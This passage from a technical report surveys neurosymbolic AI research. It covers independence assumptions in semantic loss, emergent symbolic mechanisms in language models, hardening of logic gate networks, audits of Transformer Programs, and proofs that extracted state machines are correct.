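and this reaches 1 only if the network is certain that one of the lamps is off. Training on the rule therefore rewards the network for being sure of something it cannot see. The paper proves that the same happens for constraints in general. For the addition task, it also proves that the best solutions are isolated points, which makes them harder to find by gradient descent.

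Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, reply that the bias comes from the training data. The 2024 analysis used only examples that obey the rule, whereas the semantic loss was designed for examples that break it as well. They represented the lamps by images of a 0 (off) or a 1 (on), trained in DeepProbLog with both kinds of example, and did not see the bias. But a network with a single softmax over all four combinations, which makes no independence assumption, came to favour one permitted combination whatever the input.

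Van Krieken and colleagues (2025) reply that this test was too easy. Only a pair of 1s breaks the traffic-light rule, so the labels reveal which images show a 1. They instead trained networks to tell whether two digits differ, which a network can do correctly even if it swaps 0 and 1. All 20 networks that predict the digits independently gave the right answers, but 11 had swapped the digits, a reasoning shortcut, and were confident in the wrong reading. A network that predicts the two digits jointly, trained with a different loss, correctly split its probability between the two readings.

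The two sets of experiments are compatible. Independence does little harm when each image determines its own symbol and the labels determine what the symbols mean. When either condition fails, an independent network's predictions are guesses. A programmer can restore the dependence by adding random facts to the program, but this makes the sum larger, and programs in shared benchmarks usually don't include these facts.

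### What defenders of relaxation can reply

Exact systems also train on soft probabilities, but they keep them outside the rules. Manhaeve and colleagues count the use of probabilities as an advantage because, unlike discrete truth values, they suit gradient descent. If f is the rule and x the uncertain facts, an exact system computes the average of f(x), while a relaxed one applies a smooth version of f to the average of x. The same distinction arose with the straight-through estimator, whose bias disappeared when the network mixed the squared errors instead of the results.

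Exact rules also don't guarantee correct answers. If a network reads each digit correctly 99% of the time, a perfect adder for two four-digit numbers will receive at least one wrong digit in about 8% of cases. Exact computation still shares some of fuzzy logic's faults. For "if it is a raven, it is black", the two methods give the same formula, 1 − a + ab, where a is the network's score for "raven" and b its score for "black". If a bird scores 0.6 for "raven" and 0.2 for "black", the slope is −0.8 for "raven" and +0.6 for "black", so either method will push the network harder towards deciding that the bird isn't a raven than that it is black.

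The most serious limitation is that someone has to supply the rules. DeepProbLog can learn a missing piece of a program, such as when to swap two numbers in a sorting procedure, but a person writes the rest. Van Krieken considers this a strength, since centuries of research have produced plenty of knowledge to write down, and learning the rules together with perception takes much more data and memory. That argument works for arithmetic or traffic law, but not for problems where nobody knows the rules, the kind ∂ILP and Transformer Programs were built for. Van Krieken also concedes in the thesis that most tasks in this literature are artificial, and that few public datasets need both perception and reasoning.

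In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of purely neural AI, calls more broadly for a hybrid architecture that combines large-scale learning with symbol manipulation. He also calls for large stores of knowledge, ways to reason over them, and rich internal models of the world. A softmax that has narrowed to one option would provide very little of this.

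Marcus does not require gradients to pass through the symbolic part. In his 2025 essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, he counts language models that call a code interpreter as a step towards neurosymbolic hybrids, and van Krieken's thesis likewise describes ChatGPT with external tools as a neurosymbolic system. The interpreter runs each program exactly, so no relaxation is needed, and the language model can write the rules when it needs them. But this moves the difficulty into the language model, which has to come up with the right program using a network that has no explicit symbols.

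## The view that symbols need not be built in

A language model that writes a correct program for an interpreter does something that looks symbolic, although nobody designed its network around symbols. Some cognitive scientists conclude that symbols don't have to be built in. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) state this view most fully in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* They argue that modern networks recombine ideas, produce new sentences and learn from few examples much as people do, if both are given the same tests. For example, about 67% of the sentences that GPT-2, an early language model, generated had a grammatical structure that did not appear in its training data.

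Griffiths and colleagues still give symbols a role. They note that networks learn from language and computer code, which symbolic systems generate, and that symbolic theories describe the problems a mind has to solve, even if a network solves them by other means. They also accept that new architectures alone have not made networks systematic, and they attribute much of the systematic behavior networks do show to scale and training.

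### Learning to recombine through practice

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, tested whether training alone can make an ordinary Transformer systematic. Their method, meta-learning for compositionality, keeps changing the language that the network has to learn. Training consisted of 100,000 short tasks, each with its own miniature language of made-up words. Some words stood for coloured circles and others for operations on them. This is the language that they reserved for testing:

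- "Dax" means red, "wif" means green and "lug" means blue.
- "Fep" repeats the colour before it three times, so "dax fep" is red red red.
- "Blicket" puts the colour after it between two copies of the colour before it, so "wif blicket dax" is green red green.
- "Kiki" swaps whatever stands on either side of it, so "dax kiki lug" is blue red.

The network reads up to 14 translated phrases and then has to translate new ones, such as "wif blicket dax kiki lug" (blue green red green). The words have different meanings in the next task, so memorising translations does not help. Only the skill of working out meanings from examples and combining them carries over. The weights stay fixed after training, so the network has to learn the test language from the examples in its input alone.

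Lake and Baroni gave the same language to 25 people.

| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct answers when the output was longer than in any example | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Share of errors that translated word for word | 24.4% | 56.3% |

The overall accuracies match closely partly because, during training, Lake and Baroni replaced some correct answers with typical human mistakes, at roughly the rate people made them. When the most systematic of their ten networks always gave its best answer, it made no errors. A symbolic model that combined the correct rules with human-like errors predicted people's answers about as well as the network did, so this comparison favours neither kind of model.

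The method also cut the error rate on the "jump" split of SCAN, the command-translation benchmark, from 99.27% to 0.22%. Lake and Baroni created varied tasks from SCAN by repeatedly swapping the meanings of words of the same type. But these swaps train the network to treat "jump" and "walk" as interchangeable, which is most of what the split tests. On the length split, where such swaps don't help, the network got every command wrong.

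Critics object that the training tasks supply the structure, because every miniature language came from a generator that produced only compositional languages, always with four colour words and three operations. Lake and Baroni accept that the method fails on tasks unlike those in training. Woydt and Wüst (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, conclude that it works, if at all, only in a very narrow setting. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, found that the network struggled with rules even slightly outside its training range and behaved unsystematically on many problems inside it. The range was so small that a word could mean "repeat five times" but not "repeat nine times", because no operation produced more than eight circles.

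Lake and Baroni reply that people also need practice, including years of schooling in mathematics and logic. This is a fair point about the comparison, since the adults in the experiment had used language all their lives. But it leaves open whether a network would learn to recombine from data that nobody had arranged for that purpose.

### A three-stage circuit in a language model

Large language models are a better test of this, because their training text was not designed to teach composition. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) examined Llama3-70B, an open model, as it completed patterns of three words. In an ABA pattern the third word repeats the first, and in an ABB pattern it repeats the second. After "cat sun cat" and "pen lip pen", the model should complete "dog hat" with "dog". The model got 95%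 right, even though the words were random and familiar associations between them were no help.

Yang and colleagues found three groups of attention heads:

1. In the early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" compare the words within each example and mark the third word with its role, A or B.
2. In the middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" use these roles to predict the role of the missing word, here A.
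3. In the late layers, "retrieval heads" find the word with that role in the unfinished pattern and output it.

To test this account, they copied the output of a head from one run of the model into another, a technique called patching. The examples "cat sun cat" and "sun cat cat" both end in "cat", but its role is A in the first and B in the second. If copying a head's output from the second run into the first moves the model towards the ABB answer, that output must contain information about the role and not only about the word. The score for each head was

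s = [f*(B) − f*(A)] − [f(B) − f(A)]

where f(A) and f(B) are the logits of the ABA and ABB answers before the patch, and f* gives the same logits after it. A small number of heads had high scores. For the retrieval heads, the two runs instead shared a rule and differed in their words. Switching off the highest-scoring heads of any group quickly drove the probability of the correct answer to zero. Switching off low-scoring heads in the same layers did so only when almost every head was gone.

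The roles were not perfectly abstract, because the outputs of the first two groups still contained traces of the particular words. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model only approximates the three-stage procedure. The task also has just two rules, so patching cannot distinguish a variable "A" from an instruction to copy the first word. The middle group largely overlaps with heads that other researchers had linked to "function vectors", compact codes for the task, but this overlap is consistent with both interpretations.

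The published version of the study found good evidence for the circuit in three of four model families, but the evidence in GPT-2 was unclear. Wessel, in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*, also traced it in three families and found that it works before the model is accurate. Patching in activity from runs with a different number of examples raised accuracy from 1% to 56% on prompts with no examples, and from 17% to 88% on prompts with one. Patches to the middle stage worked even between prompts that shared no words, which is strong evidence that they carry more than particular words.

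### Varied data and approximate symbols

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on the same kind of pattern. They edited a network's internal state so that its later layers would process an ABA example as ABB, or the reverse, and counted how often the answer switched to the one the other rule would give. A high rate of switching, or "flip rate," means the network represents the rule in a form that does not depend on the words.

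| What varied | Less diverse data | Flip rate | More diverse data | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 200 | About 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Vocabulary | 50 words | 0% | 500 words | Close to 100% |
| Rules (100-word vocabulary) | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Words restricted to one role | All | About 0% | None | 98% |

With 100 words and two rules, the networks solved new problems despite a flip rate of only 5%. They had found a statistical shortcut, and only much longer training raised the flip rate. Li and Webb then restricted each word to one role in training and reversed the roles afterward. Networks with the small vocabulary failed, while networks with a large one still succeeded. Accuracy on ordinary test problems would not have shown this difference.

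The architecture mattered much less. Even a plain network with no attention reached a flip rate of 100%, although it took about twice as many training steps as a Transformer. This agrees with the SCAN experiments in which nonsense verbs made Transformers generalise without any change of architecture. But the result only partly replicates that of Yang and colleagues, because the small Transformers developed the first group of heads and then applied the rule by a different method. In the network without attention, Li and Webb had to edit the whole hidden state at once, so the test shows that the network represents the rule but doesn't show how it links words to roles.

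McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, studied how networks represent that link. If a network simply added up one vector per word, "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" would come out the same. A tensor product representation avoids this by multiplying each word's vector f by a vector r for its role before adding:

representation = W(Σ_i f_i ⊗ r_i) + b

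Here ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other, and W and b only stretch, rotate and shift the result. In the simplest case, John is 1, Mary is 2, the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). If we leave out the verb, "John loves Mary" becomes (1, 2) and "Mary loves John" becomes (2, 1).

McCoy and colleagues fitted this equation to the internal vectors of seven language models and found that it approximated them closely. They also used it to edit a model's representation of what it had read. After the model read "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they moved "clever" to the other noun in that representation, and the model behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. In GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, such edits worked 90.3% of the time on average. McCoy and colleagues take this to mean that networks approximate symbol systems without being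 exact ones.

They also explain how a network can have compositional representations and still fail on new combinations. It may form orderly vectors only for the combinations in its training data. In a table of word vectors, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" can land near "queen", but if "queen" never occurs in the training text, training cannot put its vector in the right place. So finding symbol-like vectors in a network does not show that it will pass the recombination test.

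### Can gradients alone produce algebra?

Wang and Wang (2025), in *Why Neural Network Can Discover Symbolic Structures with Gradient-based Training*, offer a mathematical theory of how gradient descent could reach discrete structure. Their example is a family of operations that includes clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2. A two-layer network receives the two numbers as one-hot vectors. After a change of coordinates, its loss depends on the weights only through averages such as

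ρ = average over hidden units of (a × b × c)

where a and b are weights on the two inputs and c is a weight on the output. The network calculates perfectly if certain of these averages equal 1 and all the others equal 0. The individual weights remain continuous, and no unit has to make a hard choice.

The main theorem states that each average then improves independently of the others. For an average that should equal 1, the theory gives

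dρ/dt = C(1 − ρ)

where t is training time and C is positive. If C is constant and ρ starts at 0, then ρ = 1 − exp(−Ct), which approaches 1 exponentially fast. The theorem assumes an infinitely wide network whose weights start from a Gaussian distribution. Every product must have an odd number of factors, at least three. The weights must be real numbers, although the example uses complex ones. Finally, rotating or reflecting the weights must rotate or reflect the gradient in the same way. Wang and Wang acknowledge that networks do not have this symmetry by default, and suggest enforcing it through the architecture.

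Taken literally, these assumptions conflict. Reversing the sign of every weight is one of the permitted transformations, so it must also reverse the gradient. But the slope of abc with respect to a is bc, which stays the same when b and c both change sign. The same is true of any product with an odd number of factors. The gradient can meet both conditions only if it is zero, and then training does not change the weights. The theorem therefore does not yet explain why real networks learn clock arithmetic. The paper's algebraic results, which show that combining perfect solutions in certain ways gives further perfect solutions, do not depend on these assumptions.

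### What proofs by general models settle

General models now produce exact reasoning that few people expected from neural networks. In October 2026, as The New York Times (2026) reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Lance Fortnow, October 2026) describes the result, which came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), and an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input. It is now implausible that neural networks can't produce long, original and exact arguments.

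A correct proof does not show how the network found it. Li and Webb's small networks reached the same accuracy with and without a symbolic mechanism, and the same could be true of much larger ones. Lean is also a symbolic system outside the network. It applies fixed rules to exact expressions and rejects any step that does not follow, so a model can make many faulty attempts and still produce a valid proof. But a checker does not come up with the proof, and the new idea in Anthropic's refutation came from the model.

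A language model also makes a hard choice at each step, when it outputs one word or word fragment, which it then receives as input. Its written reasoning is therefore a sequence of discrete symbols, even if everything inside the network is continuous. Learning to predict existing text requires no gradient through these choices, because the text supplies the correct next word. Reinforcement learning doesn't require one either, since it can use REINFORCE. The success of these models counts against building Gumbel-softmax into the network, but it doesn't show that reasoning can do without discrete symbols.

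Goodale and Mascarenhas add that Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for an explanation of systematicity, and that systematic behaviour alone does not provide one. For example, a network could store every sentence of a tiny language as a list and never make a mistake.

Both other camps can reply that nobody can certify a network by examining its internals unless it has a readable program. Supporters of Transformer Programs want code that people can inspect before they rely on it, and supporters of exact reasoning want rules that hold by construction. This matters less in mathematics, because Lean can check each proof regardless of how it was produced. But a drone's next move usually comes without a proof, so its operators need to know in advance what the controller will do.

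Interpretability research could eventually provide such knowledge for ordinary networks. Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025), in *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, found the circuit that a compact Transformer uses to recombine familiar parts, confirmed it by switching components off, and described it in a form close to a program. They could then steer the network predictably by editing its activity. Accounts of large models are much less complete. An edit that works 90.3% of the time is good evidence that a model uses the structure, but a guarantee would also have to cover the remaining 9.7%.

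## Does the hardened program work, and can people check it?

Logic gate networks are a direct test of hardening, because the finished network is a digital circuit. Each neuron receives two values, a and b, from the previous layer and has to become one logic gate, such as "and", "or" or "exclusive or" (true if exactly one input is true). A gate assigns 0 or 1 to each of the four possible input pairs, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible gates. Training replaces the gates with formulas from product fuzzy logic, which also accept values between 0 and 1. For example, "exclusive or" becomes a + b − 2ab.

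The neuron computes all 16 formulas and mixes the results with softmax weights. If the weights are 0.6 for "and" and 0.4 for "or", and the inputs are 1 and 0, it outputs 0.4. After training, it keeps only the gate with the highest logit, which here is "and", so it outputs 0 for the same inputs. The neurons in the last layer form one group per class, and the network predicts the class whose group has the highest total.

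Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, trained these networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They report a discretisation gap of about 3 percentage points for their main network, which had 12 layers of 256,000 neurons. Deeper networks had larger gaps. A smaller network lost only 0.17 points on handwritten digits. After training, 49.8% of the main network's neurons were still about as undecided as untrained neurons.

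Yousefi and colleagues then switched to straight-through Gumbel-softmax, so that each neuron passed on the output of a single gate, drawn at random according to the neuron's logits. This cut the gap by 98% and left no undecided neurons. The new network matched the old one's best hardened accuracy in 4.75 times fewer training steps. Each step took about 5% longer, so training was 4.5 times faster. However, the old network was still improving when its 48 hours of training ran out.

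### Why the gap closes

Yousefi and colleagues credit the noise. If small changes to the logits barely change the loss, hardening should do little damage, and they argue that Gumbel noise steers training towards such flat regions. For a neuron with logits z, they derive

average loss = L(softmax(z/τ)) + (π²/12τ²) tr(H) + terms of order 1/τ³

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to z/τ, and its trace, tr(H), adds up the curvature along each logit. The derivation is a Taylor expansion. Gumbel noise has a variance of π²/6, and the expansion multiplies half of this by the curvature. The noise also has a nonzero average, but that has no effect, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged.

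The formula is a weak explanation of these results. It is an expansion in powers of 1/τ, so it is reliable only at high temperatures. The experiments used temperatures from 0.01 to 2, with 1 in the main runs. At τ = 0.25, where training was fastest, 1/τ² is 16 and 1/τ³ is 64, so the terms the formula leaves out may well outweigh the one it keeps. The formula also describes a network that passes noisy mixtures forward, while the successful network passed single gates. Finally, the trace Yousefi and colleagues measured was negative, whereas on a flat surface it would be close to zero.

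In *Align Forward, Adapt Backward*, Kim (2026) separated the effects of the noise and the hard choice by testing all four combinations. The table gives the largest gap, in percentage points, for six-layer networks classifying black-and-white digits at τ = 2.

| What each neuron passes forward | Without Gumbel noise | With Gumbel noise |
|---|---|---|
| A mixture of gates | 24 | 40 |
| A single gate | 0 | 1 |

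Noise on its own made the gap larger, and the hard forward pass removed it with or without noise. Yousefi and colleagues had some evidence of this in their own results, where the gap was larger when they kept the noise but dropped the straight-through step. Kim's explanation is that a neuron using a mixture of gates can output a value such as 0.4, which no single gate produces from inputs of 0 and 1, and later layers can come to rely on that value. With the hard forward pass, a neuron passes on the output of only one gate at a time, so training has to find a gate that works.

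Kim's measure counts only the effect of replacing mixtures with single gates. A second loss can arise if the inputs lie between 0 and 1 rather than being binary, because the formula for a gate then gives a different output from the gate itself. *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks* (2026) uses Kim's argument that if every neuron passes on the output of its top gate in training, the network is already running the finished circuit, so hardening changes nothing. Random draws sometimes pick another gate, which accounts for the remaining 1 point in the table.

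Gumbel noise also caused problems at low temperatures in Kim's tests, where the accuracy of the straight-through version with noise fell from about 98% to about 50%, while the version without noise was stable. Yousefi and colleagues saw no such collapse on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 54.6% at τ = 0.01 and 57.5% at τ = 1. Whether accuracy collapses therefore seems to depend on the network and the task. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026) suggests a different cause, the use of a separate logit for each gate, and proposes a representation a quarter of the size.

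### A small gap does not make a good circuit

Suppose 1,000 neurons each choose between the constants 0 and 1, the network outputs their sum, and the correct answer is always 10. If every neuron gives a weight of 0.99 to 0 and 0.01 to 1, the soft network outputs exactly 10. Each choice is close to one-hot, with an entropy of only 0.06 nats. But hardening keeps each neuron's top option, which is 0, so the hardened network outputs 0, even though a hard circuit with ten 1s would output 10. In *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Gerlach (2026) uses this construction to prove that the choices in an optimal soft network can be arbitrarily close to one-hot without the hardened circuit getting any closer to the best one.

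The discretisation gap in this example is large, so measuring it would expose the problem, but measuring entropy would not. Gerlach also tested entropy on real image classifiers by hardening one gate at a time and recording the change in the loss. The rank correlation between a gate's entropy and that change ranged from 0.02 to 0.45, depending on the layer and the network, where 1 is a perfect match. Multiplying the change in the gate's output by the slope of the loss with respect to that output gave a better predictor, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.99.

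Hardening all the gates partway through training, instead of at the end, raised the accuracy of one of these networks on CIFAR-10 from 64.6% to 66.4%. Using the better predictor to choose when to harden each gate gave 66.3%, so the timing hardly mattered. The gain seems to have come from letting the network adapt to hard gates before training ended.

Training with hard choices can produce a circuit that behaves exactly as it did in training. But the circuit from Yousefi and colleagues' main network has about three million gates, too many for anyone to read.

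### An audit of Transformer Programs

Transformer Programs should be easier to check, because they are converted into Python code with named variables. In October 2026, Lee and colleagues tested to what extent this is true. They trained 2,160 models, five for each of 48 network sizes on each of nine tasks. Earlier studies had scored each output token separately. Lee and colleagues also measured how often the whole answer was correct, since one wrong digit makes a sum wrong. The table shows the model they selected as best for each task.

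| Task | Correct tokens | Correct whole answers |
|---|---|---|
| Count each token's occurrences (histogram) | 100% | 100% |
| Sort | 100% | 100% |
| Reverse the input | 99.96% | 99.79% |
| Check one type of bracket | 99.89% | 98.60% |
| Check two types of bracket | 99.35% | 95.75% |
| Count the tokens that are equally frequent (double histogram) | 98.41% | 97.45% |
| Add, with a letter marking each digit's place | 91.52% | 39.66% |
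| Rank tokens by frequency | 82.89% | 16.45% |
| Add | 75.12% | 2.73% |

In the addition task, the operands have one or two digits, and an answer has at most five scored tokens, some of which are filler that follows the sum. A token accuracy of 75% therefore means little more than one mistake per answer on average, but almost every answer contained at least one. These results are from the best models. For the network size that did best on addition, three of the five training runs got no answers right.

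Hardening causes part of the trouble. On the addition task, accuracy on whole answers fell from 90.50% to 14.16% when Lee and colleagues extracted the program from a soft model after 71 passes through the data. The program's test was, if anything, easier, because it ignored the filler tokens. When Lee and colleagues continued the run to 500 passes, so that the falling temperature could sharpen the choices gradually, accuracy ended at 56.12%, which was much better than after sudden hardening but still 34 points below the peak.

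Results on the double histogram task depended heavily on luck. With better training data, all five runs scored above 99.89% while their choices were still soft. After their choices were hardened, they scored 32.0%, 77.3%, 92.1%, 96.9% and 100%. The soft scores were all so close to perfect that they couldn't have identified the run that would reach 100%.

### A perfect score and a missing label

The histogram program had to replace each token with the number of times it occurs, for inputs of one to seven tokens drawn from six symbols. It got every test example right. Lee and colleagues then used a solver, a tool that searches for an input that breaks a stated rule, and found that when given seven 4s, the program outputs 6s instead of seven 7s.

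The code shows why. One line selects every position that holds a 4, and the next adds them up, correctly getting 7. The last step then scores a list of possible answers that runs only from 1 to 6, because the list came from the training data, which had no example with a count of seven. The test set also missed this case, since only one in 46,656 random strings of seven tokens consists of a single repeated symbol.

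Lee and colleagues found another fault of this kind when they ran a second histogram model, the same size but with a different random starting point, on all 335,922 possible inputs. It failed on 42. Six of these contained seven identical tokens, but the other 36 contained a token that appeared six times, and 6 was on the list of answers. The model failed on those 36 because its training data included too few such cases.

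They therefore changed the training data so that about 45% of the examples had high counts, and retrained five models from scratch. After hardening, all five answered all 335,922 inputs correctly. For inputs of this size, that is as good as a proof, but it doesn't show that the models would be correct on inputs of eight tokens.

Even the corrected program does not work as a person would expect. When Lee and colleagues traced it on seven 4s, the count of 7 gave the answer 6 a higher score (8.8) than the answer 7 (−7.0). A later step added up the counts at all seven positions to get 49, and this total gave the answer 7 enough of an advantage to win, 67.8 to 54.4. A hand-written program for the task needs only one layer, one attention head to do the counting, and a table that turns the count into the answer.

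The same kind of repair failed for sorting. The five originally trained models made an average of 11 errors each across all 19,530 possible inputs. Adding the cases that had failed, such as inputs made of one repeated number, to the training data raised the average to between 34 and 230, depending on the mixture, apparently because the added examples crowded out others. After about 30 retraining runs, Lee and colleagues had one sorting model with no errors. With a slightly different mixture, the model with the same random seed made 14 errors. They present the error-free model as a lucky selection, not the product of a reliable method, but anyone who needs only one correct sorting program can still use it.

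### A program that people can explain only one input at a time

Readable code helped least with frequency ranking. The input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4 should give 4, 3, 1, because 4 occurs most often and 1 least often, but the learned program gives 4, 4, 1. Lee and colleagues traced the second position and found that the program had counted the 4s correctly. The error came from the weights that convert this count into scores for the possible answers.

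| Contribution to the score | Answer 3 (correct) | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything else | 15.89 | 15.80 |
| The count of 4s | −8.58 | −1.45 |
| Total | 7.31 | 14.35 |

Lee and colleagues then trained a larger model on more data, with more examples in which several tokens tie for first place. Whole-answer accuracy rose to 57.6%, but the test set also contained more ties. On the same input, the new program gives 4, 1, 1. It correctly counts two 3s, but this count again lowers the score of the right answer.

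This fully explains one wrong digit, which would have been harder to do with an ordinary Transformer. But each program has over 2,000 lines describing 96 attention heads and lookup tables, and one count can affect the answer both directly and through many later steps, so Lee and colleagues could not recover either program's ranking method.

Finding the causes of errors still helped to improve training. The share of addition answers that were entirely correct rose from 2.73% to 58.48% when the training data had a better balance of long and short numbers, and a larger network reached 76.30%. These training recipes changed several things at once, including the amount of data, so the gains do not measure how much reading the code helped. The improved program still calculates 19 + 22 as 31. Of the nine tasks, only histogram, sorting and double histogram ended with a model that passed a complete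 check.

### How far a solver can go

To use the solver, Lee and colleagues translate the hardened program and the rule it should obey into logical constraints. The solver then either finds an input that satisfies the program's constraints and breaks the rule, or shows that none exists. If it finds one, they run the Python code on that input to confirm the error, because the translation may be faulty. A finding that no such input exists is harder to confirm and holds only if the translation is right.

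It also holds only for the rule as written. For frequency ranking, the rule required each token to appear once, in order of frequency, but did not cover the order of tied tokens. A program could have passed that check and still broken the task's rule for ties.

Time is the main limit on these checks. For double histogram, the solver took about 100 minutes to check inputs of six tokens plus a start marker. With one more token, it had not finished after eight hours. Lee and colleagues then ran the program on all 279,936 inputs of that length and found no errors. Exhaustive testing would not extend to much longer inputs, since each extra token multiplies the number of inputs by six. Neither method covered inputs of eight tokens, which the training data included.

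Some programs can be checked on inputs of every length. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) uses C-RASP, a relative of the RASP language. A C-RASP program can count how often something has happened so far. A program for balanced brackets needs four rules. Two count the opening and closing brackets, one flags any point at which more brackets have closed than opened, and the last accepts the input if there are no flags and the two counts match. A model checker can compare two C-RASP programs on inputs of any length because the rules are the same at every position.

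Jiang and colleagues combine this with a search that makes small random changes to a program. For balanced brackets, a search that used only examples reached 99.5% accuracy on new strings. When the checker supplied a counterexample after each failed attempt, the search took 21 rounds to find a program that matched a reference program on every possible string. This method worked for 15 of 18 languages within a 300-second limit.

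This approach has considerable limits. No algorithm can settle every such question about C-RASP programs, so some checks may never finish. The comparison also needs a correct reference program. The search uses no gradients or network, so it involves no hardening. Jiang and colleagues know of no practical way to turn a trained Transformer into C-RASP.

### Proofs for inputs of any length

In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) turn a trained network into a program that is provably correct for inputs of any length. Their network is a small controller that moves around an unlimited grid of cells. At each step, it reads the symbol in one cell, writes a symbol there and moves. The grid holds all the intermediate results, so the controller only has to store which stage of the procedure it has reached.

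The controller learns from behaviour traces. Someone writes an expert program for the task, and the trace lists what this program read, what it wrote and where it moved at each step, but not its internal state. The controller has to predict each action, and it must work out for itself what to remember. In the version closest to the methods in this report, its memory is a list of weights h, one for each possible state, which it updates by

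h_t = A[x_t] h_{t−1}

where x_t is the symbol it has just read. Each column of the table A[x] belongs to one current state and uses a softmax to spread that state's weight over the possible next states. Two similar tables score the symbols to write and the moves to make. Every combination of state and symbol is therefore a soft choice, with no Gumbel noise.

Late in training, Papazov and colleagues add a growing penalty of 1 − Σp² for each column of probabilities p. Like entropy, this penalty is zero only when the column is one-hot. They then take the argmax of every column, which gives an ordinary state machine. In another version of the controller, the tables can contain any numbers, so there is no argmax to take. Instead, they run this version on random inputs, group hidden states that lie close together, and merge groups until each state has exactly one successor for each symbol.

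The version with unrestricted tables gave these results. The last column gives the length at which testing stopped, not the length at which the controller failed.

| Task | Parameters | Training traces | Longest number or input in training | Longest one passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 891 | 25 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits |
| Decimal addition | 8,227 | 250 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits |
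| Binary multiplication | 5,280 | 100 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits |
| Decimal multiplication | 162,108 | 10,000 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits |
| Simulating other programs | 4,335 | 75 | 5 symbols | 500 symbols |

In the last task, the grid contains a description of a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that can express any program, and an input for it. The controller has to run the described machine on that input. Training covered five machines, and the tests added five new ones. Adding two 5,000-digit decimal numbers made up entirely of nines takes 50,070,010 steps, and successful controllers got every step right.

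Even so, tests of this kind cannot replace a proof. Papazov and colleagues built a faulty state machine for binary addition that matches the expert on every input within the training lengths but stops too early on longer ones. It needs only 14 states, compared with the expert's 11. They also prove that no algorithm can calculate, for every pair of controllers, a length up to which testing would be enough. An older network, the Neural GPU, multiplied random 2,000-digit binary numbers without error, but on numbers with repeated digits it was reliable only up to 8 digits.

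### What is proved and what is assumed

Five of the eight proofs cover state machines extracted by the grouping method, and the other three cover machines extracted by the argmax. Each proof matches the machine's states, together with the contents of the grid, to stages of the expert program, then shows that every possible step produces the same action as the expert and leads to a matching stage. By induction, the machine and the expert behave identically for any number of steps. The extracted machines for the last task can therefore simulate every binary Turing machine on every nonempty binary input. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra wrote the proofs, Papazov and colleagues verified the arguments, and a program checks the finite list of transitions.

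The trained network is a different object, because its choices are never exactly one-hot. If each step puts 0.98 of the weight on the right next state and none of the lost weight returns, the right state has only 0.13 after a hundred steps. To extend the proof to the network, Papazov and colleagues need

μ > ε + 2ρ

where μ is the smallest lead that the right action has over any other when the memory is exactly one-hot, ε is the furthest the memory ever drifts from one-hot, and ρ is the largest rounding error in a score. If this holds, the network takes the same action as the state machine at every step.

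ε must hold for all inputs and all lengths, which no test can establish. In one reported run, the probability of the second-best option fell to about 10⁻⁷. Over 50 million steps, errors of that size could in the worst case add up to a complete loss of the right state. Longer training with a stronger penalty pushed the probabilities down to the smallest positive numbers the computer can store. This makes it very plausible that ε holds for any run someone could carry out, but that is still an assumption. For controllers with unrestricted tables, the corresponding assumption is that new inputs would never change the extracted machine. In the reported example, the machine stopped changing after 23 sampled runs.

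As with the drone controller, anyone who needs certainty can discard the network and use the state machine, which the proof covers in full.

The controllers did not need soft choices to work on long inputs. Papazov and colleagues trained two standard types of recurrent network, one plain and one gated, on the same traces for binary arithmetic. Neither has a softmax over states, yet both reached 5,000 digits in addition from 25 traces and 1,000 digits in multiplication from 100. The version with the softmax was harder to train and could not fit even small training sets for decimal arithmetic. Its advantage is that you can extract a program by taking an argmax, which is much simpler than grouping hidden states.

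The traces probably explain more of the success. They show every intermediate step of a correct method, and producing them requires someone who already has a program for the task. The proofs also require that program, because they compare the learned machine with it. This is a strong result about whether gradient descent can find an exact program, but it is much less useful for a task that nobody knows how to program.

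### When readable code gives understanding

Hardening is guaranteed to preserve the function only if the network already made the same choices in its forward pass during training, or if the right option's lead is too large for the accumulated errors to reverse. Low entropy guarantees neither condition. If a designer can't ensure either one, they can still test the hardened program, and if the set of inputs is small, they can test it on every input.

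Such a test doesn't require understanding the program, since anyone can run a histogram program on 335,922 inputs without reading its code. When there are too many inputs to try, people do have to understand the program, because a proof has to state what each part is for. Papazov and colleagues could state this for the binary adder because the method it had to match has only 11 stages, but Lee and colleagues could not do so for 96 interacting components.

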